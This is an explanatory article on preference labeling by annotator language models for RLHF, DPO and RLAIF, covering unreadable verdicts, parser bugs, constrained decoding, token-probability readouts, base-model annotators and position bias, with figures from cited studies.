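# Preference Feedback from Annotator Models That Follow Instructions Poorly

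## How a language model labels preferences, and where instruction following comes in

Developers do much of the later training of language models with comparisons. An annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward responses of that kind. The annotators were originally people, but in many pipelines a second language model now does this job, using written instructions for comparing responses. This method relies on the second model following those instructions. Some models do so only part of the time, and whether their labels are still worth training on depends on how they fail and what the labels are for.

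The model that supplies the labels is the annotator; papers also call it a judge, labeler, critic or feedback model. The model being trained is the policy. A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred.

### From a preference pair to a trained policy

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to pick the better one in each pair, and use these choices to train a reward model, which gives a single response a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

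To get from choices to scores, one has to assume something about how they relate. The popular assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. This finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

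Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the last stage of RLHF has a known best solution: the starting model, with each response made more or less likely according to its reward. Turned around, that solution expresses the reward through the policy itself, as β times the log of how much more likely the policy makes a response than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts two rewards for the same prompt. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

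loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

π is the policy's probability for a response, π₀ the starting model's, and β sets how tightly the policy stays tied to its start. In words, each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. In both methods the label does only one job, which is to decide which response goes in as y⁺. A wrong label swaps the two, and training pushes in the opposite direction.

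Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this process but uses a language model in place of people to label preferences. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI*. A model first critiqued and revised its own answers. A language model then compared pairs of answers to harmful requests, judging each pair by one of 16 written principles drawn at random. This produced 182,831 labels for harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. The name RLAIF also covers methods that train the policy directly on such labels, as DPO does. In statistical terms, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the change in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as substituting a model's probability of preferring y₁ for a person's. For them, the open questions are how well the model's probability approximates the person's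 and how its bias affects later training.

A capable language model can be a very good substitute for human annotators. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, the largest PaLM 2 model. Human raters preferred the first policy's summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 73% of the time, and the second policy's 71% of the time. The two policies tied when raters compared their summaries directly.

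### The annotation prompt

A base model is trained only to predict text. It continues an annotation prompt as it would any other document, and the most likely continuation may be a verdict, a third response or a new question. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained on written requests paired with good answers. Rafailov and colleagues note that this training carries over to instructions outside the training set, and Liu and colleagues say it also teaches models to comply with a required format. Models have both abilities to varying degrees, so two instruction-tuned models can differ widely in how long or exacting a request they can carry out.

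Annotation from a prompt is a request of exactly this sort. A trained scorer, which is a model fine-tuned on labelled pairs to output a score, has its criteria in its weights. A prompted annotator gets them from the prompt, and if it does not act on the prompt, its labels rest on something else. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, survey the forms such prompts take. Some ask for a score for one response, some for a ranking of several, and many spell out a rubric. For preference pairs the natural form is a choice between two, as in this short example:

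> Choose the better of two responses to a question.
>
> Criteria: prefer the response with fewer factual errors. If both have the same number of errors, prefer the shorter one.
>
> Steps: list the factual errors in Response A. List the factual errors in Response B. Then compare the lists.
>
> End with a single line that reads "Verdict: A" or "Verdict: B".
>
> Question: Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?
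>
> Response A: The Moon turns on its axis once in the time it takes to go round the Earth, so the same side keeps facing us.
>
> Response B: Great question! The Moon does not rotate at all, which is why one side stays hidden. People have wondered about that side for centuries, and a spacecraft first photographed it in 1959.

A program searches the annotator's output for the last line and stores the pair with A or B marked as preferred. The answer is A by the stated criteria, because the Moon rotates and Response B says it doesn't.

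The annotator might write that both responses are informative and that the choice depends on the reader, or it might answer the question about the Moon instead of comparing the responses. In either case, the program finds no verdict line, so the pair gets no label. An output with no readable verdict is a **format failure**.

Now suppose the output says that B is friendlier and gives more background, then ends in "Verdict: B". The program can read this verdict, but the annotator judged on warmth and length, while the prompt's criteria were errors and, if those didn't decide it, brevity. This is a **criterion failure**. It can also happen when the label is correct. An annotator that always picks the first response will write the correct "Verdict: A" here, and the stored pair won't show that it ignored the criteria.

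In a **step failure**, the annotator skips, merges or gets wrong a step of the procedure. It might check A for errors, find none, and give a verdict without checking B, or it might list B's mistake under A. In a real example of the second kind from Lee and colleagues, an annotator compared two summaries of a post about sick kittens, and its reasoning praised the second for mentioning a Giardia diagnosis that only the first mentioned. A step failure may or may not change the verdict. In the Moon example, an annotator that never checks B for errors could still choose A because A is shorter.

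Failing to apply the stated criteria does more damage the further those criteria depart from what the model would favor anyway. Lee and colleagues compared a bare prompt, which asked only which summary was better, with a detailed one that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage. The detailed prompt raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.4%. On helpfulness, more detail made no real difference (67.8% against 67.6%). An annotator that skipped the definitions would therefore have done almost as well on these tasks. For harmlessness, however, the same researchers' prompt asked for the *more harmful* response, and the pipeline had to mark the other one as preferred. An annotator that overlooked this wording and picked the better response out of habit would have produced a wrong label each time it correctly judged which response was better.

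Format failures depend partly on how the pipeline reads the answer. Instead of searching free text for a verdict, Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both ended the prompt just before the verdict and compared the probabilities that the annotator gave to the two possible labels, such as "1" and "2". This always produces a verdict, along with a measure of confidence that training can use in place of a yes or no. It also let Bai and colleagues use base models as annotators, with a few worked examples before each comparison. When they wanted written reasoning before the verdict, they switched to a model already trained with human feedback, which wrote better reasoning.

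### Three levels of "usable"

People who call an annotator's labels usable may mean one of three things, each more demanding than the last. The first is that the labels can be read. The second is that they agree with a reference, usually human labels, more often than chance. Label agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match, and chance agreement is 50% for two responses in random order. Assuming the reference is correct, the flip rate (the share of labels that point the wrong way) is one minus label agreement. The third is that training on the labels improves the policy.

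An annotator that writes "Verdict: A" every time passes the first level and fails the second, with an agreement of about 50%. Real annotators can partly behave this way. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to PaLM 2 models of three sizes twice, once in each order. The largest model chose the same slot both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21%, and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, on 56%. All of those answers were readable. Label agreement, computed after averaging the two passes, was 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7%, from largest to smallest. If the smallest model was no better than chance on the pairs where it chose the same slot twice, it must have been right on about 79% of the rest to reach its total. This estimate is rough, since averaging may recover the correct label for some of the same-slot pairs, but it suggests the model could often judge the summaries when it attended to them.

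The step from the second level to the third is harder to predict. In the summarization experiment, the small annotator's labels had 62.7% agreement and the large annotator's had 78.0%. Raters preferred the policy trained on the small annotator's labels to the starting model 68% of the time, against 71% for the large annotator's, a difference that was not statistically significant. After a correction for summary length, both figures were 59%. But when Lee and colleagues compared two policies trained on labels from the large annotator, one set at 76.1% agreement and the other at 78.0%, raters preferred the second policy 59% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile, but each comes from a single pair of policies, and neither supports a rule for predicting policy quality from label agreement.

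Reward-model accuracy was no better a guide to policy quality. The reward model trained on the labels at 76.1% matched held-out human choices 77.9% of the time, and the one trained on the labels at 78.0% matched only 74.2%, but the policies ranked in the opposite order. Liu and colleagues distrust this measure more generally because optimization moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent in the labelled data, and accuracy on the old pairs is weak evidence of how well the reward model scores those responses.

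Labels can also pass the second level, agreement with the reference labels, and fail the third, improving the policy. Lee and colleagues tried a further dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, and after correcting for length found no meaningful improvement over the starting model with either model labels or human labels. The human labels were the reference, so they agreed with it perfectly by definition. On harmless dialogue, the annotator agreed with the human labels on only 72.1% of pairs, but the policy trained on its labels gave harmless answers 88% of the time, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels. Human labels are also noisy. Earlier researchers estimated that human annotators agreed with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the summarization data.

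### Why developers use small or open-weight annotators

Cost is the usual reason for not using the best available annotator. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label cost 67 cents and a model label 6 cents, based on the 2023 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4 and two passes of 830 tokens (word pieces) in and 61 out. Prices have fallen a good deal since. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives $2 per million tokens in and $10 out for that model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At those rates, the same label costs about half a cent from Kimi and just under a cent from Claude, or roughly $450 against $900 for 100,000 pairs. Annotators that reason at length before answering cost more. For a dataset that is labeled only once, price is therefore a weaker reason to use a poor annotator than it used to be. Price still matters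 when the annotator must score every response during reinforcement learning, and Lee and colleagues used their smallest model for that purpose to save computation.

Privacy and control over versions are reasons to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Preference data often contains users' conversations, which stay on one's own machines if the annotator runs there. A downloaded model also stays the same. Lee and colleagues, who used hosted PaLM 2 models, warn that exact reproduction of their labels isn't guaranteed because those models were subject to change.

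None of these reasons makes an annotator bad at following instructions, although people often group small, open-weight and weak models together. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 trailed the leading closed ones by four months on average in general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

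A model's size does not determine how well it follows instructions. GPT-5 nano, a small closed model, scores 141 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, scores 146. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which researchers relied on widely for synthetic judgments, scores 122. A small model from 2025 is thus well ahead of what counted as a strong annotator two years earlier, so results for small models of the PaLM 2 generation do not automatically apply to it. A large model can also follow instructions poorly because it is a base model. The index measures general capability, so a high score does not guarantee that a model will follow a particular annotation prompt.

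## Verdicts that cannot be read

A pipeline gets each label in three steps. First, a program inserts the question and the two responses into the annotation prompt. The annotator then generates its output one token at a time until it emits an end marker or reaches the developer's length cap. Finally, a parser, usually a few lines of pattern matching, searches the output for a verdict and turns it into a label. A format failure becomes visible only when the parser finds nothing, but any of the three steps can cause it, so it doesn't always mean that the annotator misunderstood the instructions.

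### What goes wrong at each step

The prompt has to show the format of a verdict, and an annotator may copy that format instead of filling it in. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had 20 model set-ups decide legal disputes and asked for only the winner's name on the last line. Some outputs ended by repeating the options, "{party 1} or {party 2}", and so contained two verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for annotators, counts copied options such as "A/B/Tie" as invalid, along with conflicting verdicts. A hosted model's content filters may also block the prompt. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because filters blocked prompts that seemed to contain harmful material.

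The cap on output length is a common cause of missing verdicts, because an annotator that reasons before it decides writes its verdict last and may be cut off before reaching it. Some annotators refuse to answer. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, Llama 3.3 70B in particular sometimes declined to judge harmful text. Others give an answer that the prompt doesn't allow. GPT-4o-mini and two open models sometimes called two statements "somewhat_similar" when the only options were "similar" and "not_similar". In preference labeling, an annotator might similarly answer "tie" when the prompt offers only A and B. A tie may be a fair view of the pair, but it leaves the program without a valid label to store.

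Parsers can also be too strict. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) prompted models to give A or B in double square brackets, but some put the letter in bold or ended with a bare "A." Its parser tries the strict form first, then three looser ones, and records the label as missing if none matches. Each looser pattern recovers some verdicts but may misread others.

### How often annotators miss the format

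Biskupski and Kleber tested whether 37 chat models could keep to a simple output format while giving a yes-or-no verdict on a single response. They tried four formats:

- an explanation with the verdict at the end
- a verdict in double square brackets anywhere in the output
- a JSON object (a piece of text with named fields that a program can read) with other text allowed around it
- a JSON object and nothing else

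Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably produced the bracketed verdict and the JSON object with text around it. Only a few consistently returned pure JSON. Asking for the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results, so the last-line verdict in the Moon example is not the safest choice.

The researchers then kept only models whose output contained valid JSON at least 90% of the time, which cut the field from 37 to 30. This excluded every model of up to 1.5 billion parameters except Qwen2.5 1.5B, as well as the 3-billion-parameter Granite 3.1 MoE. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large closed model from Google, left off closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names and verdicts, so the researchers made their parser more tolerant to avoid excluding it. A measured failure rate thus depends partly on the parser. The test used only 15 entries, so with one output per entry a single failure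 lowers the success rate by nearly 7 percentage points.

How often a model's verdicts can be read depends on the set-up as well as the model. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave a readable verdict on only 227 of the 419 pairs (54%) in LLMBar, a benchmark for annotators, even after the researchers revised its prompt. Three other local models of similar size managed at least 417. The same copy of Llama reached 92% on another benchmark, and a hosted version gave readable verdicts on nearly all of LLMBar. The local copies ran with compressed weights, which may or may not be the reason. The researchers recommend reviewing any annotator whose verdicts are readable less than 90% of the time and removing any at around 70% or below.

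Newer models produce unreadable verdicts much less often. Suttle and Lillis, who used mostly 2025 models as annotators, checked the odd outputs by hand and discarded only 35 of 24,000 trials (0.15%). All 35 came from small models, a group that included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and open-weight models.

### A 24% failure rate with a mechanical cause

A capable annotator can still produce many unreadable outputs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare responses to 80 prompts, ten times each, and give a verdict of A, B or tie in free text. About 24% of its outputs had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The failed outputs hit the 4,096-token cap, although an explanation for this prompt normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes this to a repetition loop, a known fault in which a model that always picks the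 most likely next token keeps repeating the same passage. Ayyagari thinks that setting Gemini's reasoning budget to the minimum of 128 tokens triggered the loop. If this is right, the 24% reflects a generation bug and is not evidence that Gemini compared the responses badly.

Ayyagari then had the API force each output into a schema, a fixed set of fields with an explanation followed by a verdict. The failures almost disappeared, and at least 99.8% of verdicts in the main experiment were valid. Ayyagari points out that the schema's closing brackets can't fully explain this, because a loop inside the explanation field would still run to the cap. Enforcing the schema seems to have prevented loops from starting, but the experiment did not establish how.

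### Parsers that misread

Misread verdicts are harder to detect than unreadable ones because they produce wrong labels without being counted as parse failures. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade a small model's trivia answers as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. Their parser first checked whether the output contained "CORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the parser recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT.

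The bug was visible in the totals, which were 190 correct, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear, with 100% initial accuracy for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers had already read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer, so the count of 0 incorrect had to be wrong. They fixed the parser by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small annotators, guards against the same mistake. It also takes the last match when an output contains several verdicts, and counts an output with no match as a failure to follow instructions.

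A preference pipeline could have a similar bug if its parser looks for "Response A" before "Response B". Most written comparisons mention both, so the parser would label nearly every pair A. If the responses are in random order, A should win about half the time. A share far from half means that either the parser or the annotator favors one position, and reading twenty raw outputs is usually enough to tell which. A developer who has kept the raw outputs can then repair the labels without paying for new calls.

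### Dropping or filling the gaps

Suppose an annotator compares 10,000 pairs, 24% of its verdicts are unreadable, and 75% of the readable ones match the reference. Dropping the unreadable ones leaves 7,600 pairs, or 76%, at 75% label agreement. The alternative is to fill every gap with a default choice, say Response A. With the responses in random order, the default is right half the time, so agreement over all 10,000 pairs is

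0.76 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69

When the response order is random, filling in unreadable verdicts with a default of A adds about 1,200 right labels and 1,200 wrong ones, so these labels contain no information about which response is better. If the order isn't random, the result can also be misleading. In a dataset that always lists the human-preferred response first, the default is always right, and measured agreement rises to 81%.

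Dropping pairs with unreadable verdicts is therefore the better default, but it's harmless only if failures are random across pairs. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs are long, and the annotator fails on 80% of those and 10% of the short ones. That again makes 2,400 failures, but only 400 long pairs survive, and their share of the data falls from 20% to about 5%. Suppose also that the annotator is right on 76% of the short pairs and 57% of the long ones. Agreement on the surviving pairs is still 75%, but it would be 72% if the annotator had answered every pair at those rates. The reported figure overstates the annotator's agreement, and the policy gets very little training on long responses.

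Failures cluster in practice. Most of the 12 models that Biskupski and Kleber tested on their full data produced the right format about 99% of the time. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, models of up to 32 billion parameters commonly fell to 74–85% on a set of jailbreak attempts. Each entry in that set held two question-and-answer pairs and could include long strings of junk characters. Ayyagari found no identifiable group of prompts behind Gemini's failures, but the failures were still uneven. Most items kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, so the rest must have lost nearly four in ten or more on average for the total loss to reach 24%.

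The way unreadable verdicts are counted affects some results more than others. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) compared modes of a system for answering drug questions, and 47–50% of verdicts on one mode were unreadable, compared with 30–35% on another. The first mode came out best when the researchers dropped unreadable verdicts, and the second when they counted them as "No". The choice mattered less in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), where the smallest of seven models gave unreadable verdicts 23% of the time. Switching between counting unreadable verdicts as positive, counting them as negative and dropping them changed a model's error rate by at most 6 points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven.

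Refusals need to be counted separately, because they depend on the topic and a better parser won't recover them. They also make annotators hard to compare, since each annotator's agreement rate covers only the pairs it judged. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore recomputes each comparison on the items that all the annotators answered. The same precaution makes sense when choosing between annotators for a preference dataset.

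### Constrained decoding

One standard fix is constrained decoding, which prevents unreadable output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each token that would break the required format to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. Suppose the annotator gives a 57% probability to the right label, 19% to the wrong one and 24% to words that are not labels. Dividing the two labels' probabilities by their sum, 0.76, raises them to 75% and 25%.

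Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the requested format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the format permits the correct answer. The proof works because the probability of the correct answer is divided by each step's Z, which is never more than one. But their accuracy measure counts an unreadable answer as wrong, and the division raises the probability of wrong answers too. In the example, the right label goes from 57% to 75%, but it already accounted for 75% of the readable outcomes. For preference data, the guarantee therefore applies to the number of right labels, and their share may be no higher than if unreadable verdicts were dropped.

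It is less clear whether constraints hurt accuracy in practice. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics and letter puzzles, and traced most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B, and that asking for the format without enforcing it had a much smaller effect. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the proof holds the reasoning fixed, whereas a constraint on the whole output can change it. It's safer to let the annotator reason freely and constrain only the verdict, and to test the actual annotator with and without the constraint to see whether agreement changes.

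Ordinary constrained decoding does not prevent truncation. Kato and Tarashima (2026) explain in *TruncProof* that generation still stops at the token cap, leaving half a JSON object. At each step, their method calculates the fewest tokens needed to finish the object and excludes any token that would leave too little room. A simpler remedy is to ask for the verdict first, but Biskupski and Kleber found that this made verdicts slightly worse on average, especially for smaller models.

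### Reading token probabilities

The other standard fix is the one that Lee and colleagues used, which compares the probabilities of the labels "1" and "2" instead of parsing text. The preference for the first response is

P("1") / (P("1") + P("2"))

When the researchers wanted reasoning, they called the annotator twice. In the first call, it wrote its reasoning. For the second, they put that text back into the prompt, added "Preferred Response=" and read the probabilities of the two possible answers. This way, the verdict can't get lost at the end of a long output, because the program sets where it appears.

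For a verdict of one token, the two fixes make the same comparison. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) notes that allowing only two labels rescales their probabilities without changing their ratio. The confidence these probabilities express may be of little use if the annotator is weak. In *RLCD* (2023), LLaMA-7B often gave only faint preferences, and a reward model trained on them also had very weak preferences.

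The ratio also hides how likely the annotator was to give either label. Probabilities of 60% and 20% produce a preference of 75%, and so do 0.6% and 0.2%, where the annotator was almost certain to write something else. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model went on to write. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed on 66.2% of opinion questions and 51.4% of questions from MMLU, a knowledge test, mainly because of refusals and openings such as "Sure". The written answers were more accurate on MMLU, at 41.0% against 34.9%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the mismatch was about 13% on both sets. These are old models answering multiple-choice questions, but it is easy to check for the same problem in preference labels by recording the total probability on the two labels and inspecting the pairs where it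 is low.

Scores need extra care because a number can take up several tokens. The annotator in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, rated responses from 0 to 100 and produced each score one digit at a time. Reading only the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8 without raising an error. The researchers found this problem in a test beforehand and used constrained decoding instead.

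### What neither fix repairs

Both methods always return a verdict, even when the annotator has no basis for one. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks with structured output. Constraints brought all of them to 100% valid output, from as low as 78.6%. They also raised accuracy when the only error was in the format, such as a price written as text instead of a number. But on a task that required a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search, with or without constraints. Another model included both actions under constraints, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

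In preference labeling, a forced verdict may likewise be a guess. If the 24% of unreadable verdicts in the earlier example came from a generation bug, forcing them might add 2,400 labels at 75% agreement. If they came from pairs that the annotator could not judge, forcing them gives the same 69% overall agreement as filling in a default, and the refusals become indistinguishable from other labels. Having people label a sample of the pairs that were unreadable before the fix, and measuring agreement on those alone, would show which is the case.

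A verdict can also be readable but contradict the annotator's reasoning. Suttle and Lillis noticed that the party on the last line sometimes differed from the one the argument favored. They still used the last line as the verdict, because checking the reasoning would have meant going through all 24,000 trials by hand.

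## Readable labels that do not follow the criteria

An annotator model that is forced to choose a label can still fail to apply the criteria. Anything that makes one label more likely than the other affects the training data, even if it is unrelated to the criteria. The problem is clearest in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

### Base models as annotators

*RLCD*, a 2023 paper from Meta and UC Berkeley, used two base models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, as annotators in a baseline for its own method. Current models of those sizes are much stronger. For each of about 40,000 conversations, the base model wrote two replies. The annotation prompt then showed the conversation, an instruction and the replies as options (A) and (B), and ended with "The answer is:". The label came from the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)". For helpfulness, the instruction was always to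 choose the more helpful response. For harmlessness, it was drawn at random from 16 that Bai and colleagues had written.

The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and compared its choices with 2,000 human labels. They later repeated the harmlessness test with a few worked examples in the annotation prompt. The reward models agreed with people on these shares of pairs:

| Annotator | Harmlessness | Harmlessness, with worked examples | Helpfulness |
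|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.6% | 40.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 57.0% | 66.2% |

Random guessing on 2,000 pairs would almost always score within about two points of 50%. The 35.6% for LLaMA-7B is too far below that range to be explained by chance, so the reward model must have learned to favor something that people marked as more harmful.

The researchers guess that when the prompt asks which response is "less harmful", a small base model may pick the more harmful one because the word "harmful" appears in the prompt, ignoring word order and the word "less". They did not test this directly, but it fits the helpfulness results, where the key word in the prompt names the quality people want and even LLaMA-7B's labels produced a reward model that beat chance.

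Another possible cause is that several of the 16 instructions also asked for helpfulness, and a helpful answer to a harmful request is harmful. To test this, the researchers tried four instructions that mentioned only harm, toxicity, ethics or offense, but the policy trained on LLaMA-7B's labels still did badly. GPT-4, as grader, preferred the policy from the researchers' own method on 80% of prompts, compared with 85% under the original instructions. Mixed criteria can therefore explain only a small part of the problem.

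When the researchers rounded all of LLaMA-7B's labels to a plain yes or no, the resulting policy lost to their own method just as often as before, so faint preferences were not the main problem either. The result suggests that many of the labels favored the wrong response.

These percentages describe reward models trained on the labels. The labels themselves may have agreed with people more or less often, because training can average out scattered errors but can also magnify a consistent one. The human labels contain errors too. Despite the 45.7% figure for LLaMA-30B, the researchers thought, judging by sample outputs, that the policy trained on its labels avoided harmful replies reasonably well. They saw little benefit from LLaMA-7B's labels.

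Worked examples raised LLaMA-30B's figure to 57.0% but did not clearly improve the policy, which gave almost every message the same unhelpful reply. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it answered that it wasn't sure how it could help. The researchers suspect that the worked examples, which dealt only with harmlessness, caused this.

### Producing a difference and recognizing it

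*RLCD* proposes a method for labeling preference pairs without having an annotator compare the replies. The base model writes one reply after a cue such as "(harmless response)" and another after "(harmful response)", and the program stores the reply to the harmless cue as preferred. The two replies usually differ more than two replies to the same prompt would.

To find out how much the labels mattered, the researchers had the same base model relabel these contrasting pairs with the annotation prompt. They trained one policy on each set of labels and had GPT-4 compare the two. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 chose the policy trained on the original labels on 86% of prompts for harmlessness, 86% for helpfulness and 89% for story outlines. With LLaMA-30B, the shares were 55%, 47% and 36%. Relabeling therefore made the policy much worse with the smaller model. With the larger model, it made little difference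 on harmlessness and helpfulness, and it improved the results on outlines.

LLaMA-7B could thus write a more harmful reply on request but could not reliably pick it out when asked. A base model has learned only to predict the next words, and a cue in parentheses just before a reply changes which words are likely. Comparing two options by a criterion is a different task, and its answer depends on a single token at the end. The labels from the cues were not accurate either. The reward model trained on them agreed with the human harmlessness labels on only 52.4% of pairs, though that is 17 points better than with the annotation prompt.

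Small instruction-tuned models can also produce readable labels that match human judgments poorly. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) collected new human labels for 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data and had four instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters label the same pairs. They constrained the models' output so that every label was readable. The 1-billion-parameter model's labels did not correlate with the human ones, and the other three models' labels had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match.

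Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived labels without asking the models for an answer, by counting the response with the lower perplexity as preferred. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well. These labels correlated better with human labels than the models' answers did. On this measure, instruction-tuned models were only marginally closer to people than their base versions, except for Mistral 7B, where tuning made a larger difference. Instruction-tuned models also agreed with their base versions more than they agreed with people.

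The study shows that a small model's answer can carry less information about human preferences than the model's own word probabilities. It does not show what instruction tuning adds to prompted annotation, because it never prompted the base models for a verdict. It also had models choose the better response without telling them what "better" meant.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter model. Each scored texts against 24 written criteria in three tasks. As a basic check, real texts had to score higher than scrambled ones at least 80% of the time. The 12-billion-parameter base model failed this check in every task, while its instruction-tuned version passed. The 8-billion-parameter base model passed or nearly passed, but it used only the scores 0 and 10. Its instruction-tuned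 version was not much better at distinguishing texts, and gave the same score on 67–95% of calls. The researchers conclude that base models of these sizes cannot judge texts from a rubric.

### Position bias

Most instruction-tuned annotators do compare the responses, at least on some pairs. On others, the slot decides. Let s be the share of pairs that an annotator decides by slot, and q its accuracy on the rest. If the responses are in random order, the slot is right half the time, so

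agreement = (1 − s)q + s/2

With s = 0.5 and q = 0.8, agreement is 0.40 + 0.25, or 65%. An annotator with no position bias that is right on 65% of all pairs would score the same, but its labels would have a different problem.

Asking about each pair in both orders distinguishes the two. When the annotator chooses by slot, it picks the same slot both times, so its preferred response changes with the order. The share of such pairs gives s, and agreement on the remaining pairs gives q. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with the numbers above, dropping these pairs removes 2,500 right labels and 2,500 wrong ones, leaving 5,000 pairs with 80% agreement.

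The formula is exact when agreement is averaged over both orders, because when the model contradicts itself on a pair, one verdict is right and the other is wrong. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) report both of the formula's inputs in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. On 100 ordinary pairs, Falcon-180B-Chat, asked to reason first, had 57% agreement and gave the same verdict in both orders on only 14 pairs. The other 86 pairs account for 43 of the 57 percentage points, so the model must have been right on all 14 consistent pairs. Without the reasoning, it was consistent on 52 pairs, and the same calculation shows that it was right on 50 of them.

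Even without position bias, Falcon might have judged the other 86 pairs less well, because the consistent pairs were probably the easiest. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), annotators compared texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students to understand, and position bias occurred mostly on pairs that were close in the ranking. So s depends on the pairs as well as the annotator. In preference training, both responses often come from the same model and are close in quality, so s may be higher than on a benchmark that compares different models. Dropping contradictions also removes mainly close pairs, so the policy gets little training on fine distinctions.

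Contradictions can also come from random guessing rather than position bias. An annotator that guesses at random on a pair will pick the same slot twice half the time. The rest of its guesses look consistent and pull the estimate of q toward 50%. Contradictions from guessing alone should split evenly between the slots, whereas position bias favors one of them.

Small models often have a strong position bias, as the smallest PaLM 2 model did. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of 1,120 pairs. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of them, Qwen3 4B on 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%. But Qwen3 4B was far more consistent than the larger Llama 3 8B, and large models can be as biased as small ones. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four annotator models had to choose between two summaries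 and could not call a tie. They picked the same position in both orders on between 24% of pairs, for gpt-oss-120b, and 53%, for DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the largest open-weight models.

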